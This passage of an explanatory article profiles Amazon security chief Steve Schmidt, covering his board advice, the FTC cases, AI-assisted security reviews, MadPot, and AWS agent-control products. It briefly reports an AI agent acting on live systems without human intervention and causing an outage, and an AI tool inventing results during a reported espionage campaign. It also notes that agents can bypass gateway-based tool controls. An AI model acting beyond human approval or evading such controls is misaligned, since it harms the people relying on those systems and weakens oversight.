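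Schmidt uses the last part to argue for spending on future threats, which he considers the hardest part of the job. His favourite example is multi-factor authentication with physical security keys. Amazon took four or five years to introduce it, so the company had to start well before it needed the protection. But a list of attacks that Amazon escaped also makes its security team look good, and directors would learn at least as much from attacks that nearly succeeded.

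He advises other security chiefs to avoid jargon, keep the format of their reports constant and choose two or three measures that really matter. To directors he suggested six subjects for questions, which MacLellan set out in Fortune in 2023:

1. **Ownership.** Who is responsible for security? Schmidt thinks it should be the heads of the business divisions, because their staff will not take it seriously if they don't.
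2. **Visibility.** Does the company have an up-to-date list of all its equipment, software and data?
3. **Access.** Who can see which data, why do they need it, and for how long?
4. **Priorities.** Which data and systems matter most, and how does the company protect them?
5. **Layers.** If one defence fails, what is behind it, and has anyone tested it?
6. **Response.** What will the company do after an attack, and has it rehearsed?

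A director can ask all of these without technical training, and Schmidt does not think every board needs a security expert. But Amazon's own board has had one: Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, who stepped down in 2026. A few months later the company named Kevin Mandia, the founder of the breach-investigation firm Mandiant, to the board (Bishop, *Amazon’s new board member is a cybersecurity founder*, 2026). He joined on 8 September 2026, according to Post & Parcel's *Cybersecurity expert joins Amazon's Board of Directors* (2026). Mandia also runs Armadin, a startup that uses AI to test companies' defences by attacking their networks, so he is well placed to question what Schmidt tells the board.

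### re:Inforce and the message about human error

Schmidt has made much of his public case at re:Inforce, AWS's conference on cloud security. His part in it shrank after he left AWS:

- **2019:** Schmidt gave the keynote at the first re:Inforce, in Boston.
- **2020:** AWS cancelled the event because of the pandemic.
- **2021:** He gave the keynote again in August, at an online event.
- **2022:** He returned to the Boston stage as Amazon's chief security officer, alongside Moses.
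- **2023 and 2024:** The keynote passed to the CISOs of AWS, first Moses and then Betz.
- **2025:** Herzog gave it in Philadelphia, two weeks or so into the job.
- **2026:** AWS advertised main-stage sessions by Herzog and by Chet Kapoor, its vice president for security, search and observability.

Schmidt still speaks at AWS's other events. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) reports on an interview he gave in December 2026 at re:Invent, AWS's general conference.

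According to CRN, he said in the 2021 keynote that reducing "flat-out human mistakes" would take the world more than halfway to being secure. Judging by the five-whys reviews, he wants both more careful people and systems in which mistakes are harder to make. AWS had already taken this approach after the Capital One breach, when it redesigned its metadata service so that a customer's error would do less harm.

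Schmidt also says that security is every employee's job. He told MacLellan that he regards a "no" from a security team as a failure. If the team keeps refusing requests, engineers learn to avoid it, and it finds out about new products too late. He would rather have engineers consult it early and judge it by how much it speeds up their work. Herzog made a similar argument in 2025, telling the audience that customers with mature security were adopting generative AI faster, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though this may be because well-run companies are better at both.

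re:Inforce also sells AWS products. In its review of the 2025 event, AWS listed new features, including an expansion of its threat-detection service GuardDuty, and 44 security companies were due to attend in 2026. A customer who believes that people will always make mistakes has a reason to buy tools that prevent or catch them. The belief may well be right, but Schmidt's "more than halfway" is a slogan and not a measurement.

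### Criticism of how Amazon guarded customer data

In November 2021, two months before Schmidt's appointment, the non-profit newsroom Reveal and the magazine Wired published an investigation by Will Evans into security at Amazon's retail business. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff, Evans reported that Amazon had let too many employees look up customers' purchases and had lost track of where it kept some of its data. Amazon disputed this account and defended its record. MacLellan also mentions a case of employee bribery at Amazon in 2021.

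All this happened before Schmidt was responsible for the retail business. The reorganisation extended AWS's standards to the part of Amazon that Evans had criticised. Schmidt says the idea came from Jassy's experience at AWS, but the timing suggests that the criticism may have played a part.

The FTC announced two cases on 31 May 2023, when Schmidt had been in the post for more than a year. Most of the conduct was older:

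| Case | What the FTC alleged | When | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, Amazon's home-camera company | Staff and contractors had far too much access to customers' private videos, and weak protection let hackers take over accounts | Staff spying in 2017, before Amazon bought Ring in 2018; account takeovers in 2019 and 2020 | $5.8 million |
| Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant | Amazon kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to delete data fully when parents asked | Mainly from 2018 until before Schmidt's appointment | $25 million |

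Amazon disputed the FTC's claims about both products and denied breaking the law, but said it had settled to put the matters behind it. Ring said it had dealt with the problems years earlier, before the FTC began its inquiry. Because the cases were settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

Schmidt's rules are supposed to prevent the kind of failure at issue in the Ring case. He told MacLellan in 2023 that Amazon employees can access data only if their job requires it at that moment, which is the opposite of what the FTC described at Ring. The Alexa case is mainly about how long a company may keep recordings, which security staff do not usually decide alone.

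The settlements imposed requirements that applied during Schmidt's tenure. Ring had to set up a privacy and security programme that limited who could watch customers' videos, and to use multi-factor authentication for staff and customer accounts. It is hard to judge how well Amazon has restricted access to customer data since 2022, because the main evidence is Schmidt's own description of the rules.

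## Schmidt on AI as a security risk and a security tool

In early 2025 Schmidt said a person had to judge whether an AI system had made the right decision. By December 2026 Amazon's security engineers were directing automated systems, and he stressed that people should approve the more drastic steps. His advice on company data, the subject he began with, has changed much less.

### From company data to generative AI

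Fortune (2023) quoted Schmidt in November as saying that many businesses at risk of cyberattack "don't even know it yet". At the time, he was suggesting that directors ask, among other things, what data their company has and who can see it. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, makes both questions harder to answer, because staff can paste data into an outside service or have an internal one search everything the company has stored.

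In the February 2025 interview with AWS, Schmidt gave security chiefs two tasks. The first was to find out where their staff were using generative AI. He said Amazon could see this centrally, but most companies could not.

The second was to control what the AI retrieves. Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the AI model along with the user's question. If the search ignores permissions, a junior employee who asks about pay may get an answer based on the directors' salaries. Schmidt wanted such systems to return only what the user is allowed to see at that time, from that place and on that device. Amazon's internal systems already checked whether a laptop was up to date, what its user's job was, and whether that person normally worked at that hour. He thought the software industry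 had not yet fully solved the problem for generative AI.

### AI in application security reviews

Schmidt's main example of AI as a security tool is the application security review, which every new AWS service or feature must pass before launch. Security engineers examine the code and design and work out how someone might attack them. Schmidt described the process in Runtime's *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt*. The interview is undated, but Runtime's *Why AI agents aren't attacking your database (yet)*, a newsletter with excerpts from it, includes other news from about 10 June 2025. He said his teams reviewed thousands of applications a month, and that reviews could add months to a project. The AI-assisted version works like this:

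1. Amazon trains a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, on its past reviews. The training material includes the software before and after each review and the changes that fixed its flaws.
2. The model examines a new application and flags anything that resembles an earlier flaw.
3. A person checks what the model has flagged.
4. The person's corrections go back into the training material, so that the model improves.

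Schmidt described the last step when talking about code written by AI, but it presumably applies to security reviews too.

He said senior engineers usually find more flaws than new engineers do, and the model gives newcomers some of that experience. This is plausible, but a model trained on old reviews will probably be best at finding familiar kinds of flaw, and an inexperienced engineer may not notice what it has missed.

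In February 2025 Schmidt predicted that AI would eventually cut human work on these reviews by 60 to 70 per cent, though he said the method was "still in the science stage". In June he told Runtime that AI had significantly sped up the reviews but gave no percentage, so the earlier figure remains a forecast. He planned to use the time saved for deeper reviews and for applications that nobody had examined before. In CyberScoop's *How Amazon Web Services uses AI to be a security ‘force multiplier’* (2025), he rejected the idea that AI would replace junior security staff.

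### Human review and the 2026 outages

Schmidt told Runtime that Amazon did not put code written by a language model into use until a person had reviewed it, because the models are "not perfect". He still expected AI to make fewer careless mistakes than people. C programmers, for example, still use some functions known to be unsafe, and he said Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, would never suggest them.

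Schmidt explained his caution at an AWS event on 10 June 2025, according to AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025). AI models are nondeterministic, so the same question can get different answers. He distinguished between asking an AI system a question and letting it act. He said a skilled person must confirm that an action is right in the circumstances before the system takes it.

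In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarised reports by the Financial Times and CNBC based on internal documents. According to the Financial Times, a document for a meeting about the failures first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

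Amazon disputed this. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, telling Fortune (2026) that junior engineers did not need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 important systems needed two reviews. Both accounts may be true if the two reviews applied to all changes to those systems, not just AI-assisted ones.

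If Amazon's account is right, nobody broke Schmidt's rule about AI-written code, but the rule would not have prevented the failure. The AI tool only answered a question. The engineer, who was supposed to be the safeguard, trusted the answer too much and acted on it.

A separate outage, which affected the AWS service Cost Explorer, may have breached his principle more clearly. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, fix a problem without intervening. The employee counted two such outages, both small. Amazon denied that the second had affected AWS, but said it now required a colleague's review before anyone got access to live systems.

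### Has AI helped defenders more than attackers?

In the mid-2025 Runtime interview, Schmidt said defenders were using AI far more effectively than attackers, though he didn't know how long this would last. Attackers mostly used AI to write more convincing phishing emails, but it also let less skilled people produce malicious code. Amazon had not yet seen a sophisticated attack in which someone named a target in plain English and an AI system did the rest.

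Five months later, the AI company Anthropic described something close to that in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, and the AI sometimes invented results, so the campaign did not fully meet Schmidt's description.

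Schmidt may well have been right about what Amazon had seen by June 2025, but Anthropic's report made his description look dated within months. His claim about who benefits more is harder to check because he gave no common measure for comparing the two sides.

According to Knight, Schmidt said in an interview at re:Invent in December 2026 that state attackers such as Russia and China could now attack much more widely but were "not necessarily getting better at what they do". This would make AI dangerous mainly for organisations that such attackers previously had no time to target. The publicity for a May 2026 podcast, TechCrunch's *why your AI agents are your biggest security risk* (2026), instead said that Schmidt had watched attackers at every skill level get sharper, though this is the podcast's wording and not necessarily his.

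### What MadPot can measure

Much of Schmidt's evidence about attackers comes from MadPot, Amazon's network of decoys that look like ordinary web servers and databases. Real customers have no reason to use them, so nearly anyone who connects is either scanning the internet or attacking. Amazon studies the tools attackers leave behind and uses what it learns to block similar traffic to its customers. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Pulls Back the Curtain on 'MadPot,' Its Internal Security Intelligence Tech* (2023), the AWS engineer Nima Sharifi Mehr came up with the idea in the late 2010s, and the findings help improve AWS security products such as GuardDuty.

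Schmidt told Runtime that MadPot recorded about a billion potential threat interactions a day. Language models let engineers search these records in plain English. For example, an engineer can ask for everyone who attacked a certain version of a database through networks that a known group uses.

His figures on speed need more care:

| When | What Schmidt said | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| About June 2025 | Someone discovers a new decoy | About 90 seconds |
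| About June 2025 | Someone tries to break into it | Within 3 minutes |
| December 2026 | An adversary trips a detection sensor | 87 seconds |

In December 2026 Schmidt used the 87-second figure to show how fast attacks had become, and said it used to take hours at least. But discovering a decoy and tripping a sensor may be different events, and even if they are the same, the time fell only from 90 to 87 seconds. The big change came earlier, since Schmidt said in 2025 that attackers used to wait a day or two between finding a machine and trying to break in. He also said that year that attackers were not generally using AI for automated break-ins, so AI probably does not explain most of that change.

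MadPot may also measure common attacks better than sophisticated ones. Schmidt told Runtime that sensible attackers use the simplest method that works and save their best for very hard targets. A decoy that looks like an ordinary server will mostly attract ordinary methods, so what it records is weak evidence that state attackers aren't becoming more skilled. It does sometimes catch advanced attackers. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that MadPot detected attempts to use a flaw in Citrix software before the flaw was public, and that the attempts were traced to an advanced group.

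Schmidt's newest example is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. In *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, Riley (2026) reported on a post by CJ Moses, now CISO of Amazon Integrated Security. MadPot recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before PHP's maintainers released a fix. Moses did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws, and it was unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

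A decoy can also record an attack that nobody recognises until the flaw becomes public. Riley wrote that MadPot "recorded" the attempt, while Knight made the stronger claim that it "flagged" such attempts before disclosure. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the earliest related activity seen by GreyNoise's own sensor network to 21 October. That doesn't contradict Amazon, because GreyNoise's published data begin on that day.

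No break-in had been confirmed by 22 October, but six days later Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. Amazon argued that companies should fix such flaws in hours rather than the 7 or 30 days many allow themselves.

The flaws had been in PHP for years before an audit paid for by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them. The audit was meant to help defenders, but details leaked before the planned release of the fix.

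### Advice on AI agents

An agent that can run code or change files can do damage even if nobody attacks it. Schmidt's advice on agents, spread over several interviews and events, comes to four main points:

- **Know which ones you have.** In early 2025 he told companies to find out where they used generative AI. The TechCrunch podcast returned to the subject in 2026 with "shadow AI", which usually means tools that staff adopt without their employer's approval.
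- **Contain them.** An agent should be able to reach only the systems and data that it needs, so that a mistake or a break-in stays small.
- **Tie each action to a person.** According to the podcast's publicity, Amazon traces every agent action back to a human. In June 2025 Schmidt had also said an agent must stay within the permissions of the person using it, and that its owner must be able to prove to regulators what it did.
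- **Keep people in charge of the most serious steps.** In December 2026 he said people still had to approve security measures that could be intrusive.

An employee in accounts might ask an agent to find out why a payment failed. If the agent has its own broad access, it might read personnel files that the employee could not open. If it has only the employee's access, it can't read them, and the log records whose request it was carrying out. The agent could still cancel the wrong payment, so approval matters as well.

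The last point is narrower than what Schmidt said at the AWS event in June 2025, when he wanted a skilled person to confirm actions in general. But he already expected the change, and told Runtime at about the same time that agents would soon fix problems automatically within limits set by people. The compromise makes sense because attacks can move faster than people can approve each response. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are harmless enough to automate, which is difficult in a large system. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that Schmidt also wants people to challenge an AI system's conclusions and ask how to prove them.

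Companies can follow this advice without buying anything from Amazon, but AWS sells products for much of it. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) describes stronger safeguards and lower prices as how AWS is trying to win over businesses while Microsoft and Google catch up. Schmidt's warnings, even when sound, therefore help sell Amazon's products.

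One of these products, AWS Continuum, takes the same gradual approach to human approval. *AWS launches Continuum to find and fix code vulnerabilities at machine speed* (Riley, 2026) explains that Continuum collects known flaws, scans for more and ranks them by the harm they could do. It then tries to exploit each flaw in an isolated copy to confirm the flaw is real, and recommends a fix. Customers start in a "learn" mode, with a person involved, and can later switch to an "enforce" mode. AWS launched it in June 2026 as a limited preview and in December extended it to live attacks and AI agents.

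### What Greenlight can prove

AWS released AWS Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026. It is meant to keep AI agents within rules that customers set. It relies on automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a system obeys a rule in every case that its model of the system covers. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, contrasts this with ordinary testing, which checks only the situations that someone has thought to try.

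In the re:Invent interview, Schmidt said that for most customers the most important rules concern their data, and that they need to be able to prove whether it is accessible. He said this sounds simple but is very hard in a large system spread over many machines. Several sets of permissions may apply to one file, and together they may allow something that none of their authors intended.

AWS has explained the method for Zelkova, an older tool that checks access policies, and Greenlight presumably uses similar logic. Zelkova translates a policy into a mathematical formula. Let P(x) mean that the policy permits a request x, and F(x) mean that the customer wants to forbid it. A program called a solver then looks for any request for which both are true:

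- **If no such request can exist,** the solver has proved that the policy never permits what the customer wants to forbid.
- **If the solver finds one,** it has found a hole in the policy, and the customer can fix it.

The solver can cover far more requests than any test could because it does not have to try them one at a time. AWS was already selling a related product that checks AI answers against a customer's written policy, so Wheatley is wrong to write that AWS had not offered automated reasoning in customer services until the day before Greenlight's launch.

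AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which announces an update to that product, acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. This is the main limitation. If F(x) leaves out something the customer cares about, the data may be exposed even though the proof is correct.

A proof also covers only what the model includes. Another AWS product controls which tools an agent may use, blocking everything by default until customers allow particular actions. But AWS specifies that this applies to traffic routed through its gateway, so an agent that can reach a database another way could avoid the check.

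An agent can also make mistakes within its permissions. Even if a proof shows that an agent can change only its own user's files, the agent could still delete the wrong one.

Greenlight thus leaves customers with much the same job as the shared responsibility model does. In 2019, after the Capital One breach, Schmidt argued that only customers know what they intend to do with their resources. With Greenlight, they must state those intentions precisely enough for a solver to check. Capital One, for example, could have written a rule that only approved accounts may read its customers' data. But the intruder used the firewall's credentials, so if the approved accounts had included the firewall's, the policy would have passed the check and still let the intruder read the data. A rule that the firewall may never read that data would have made the check fail and revealed the problem.
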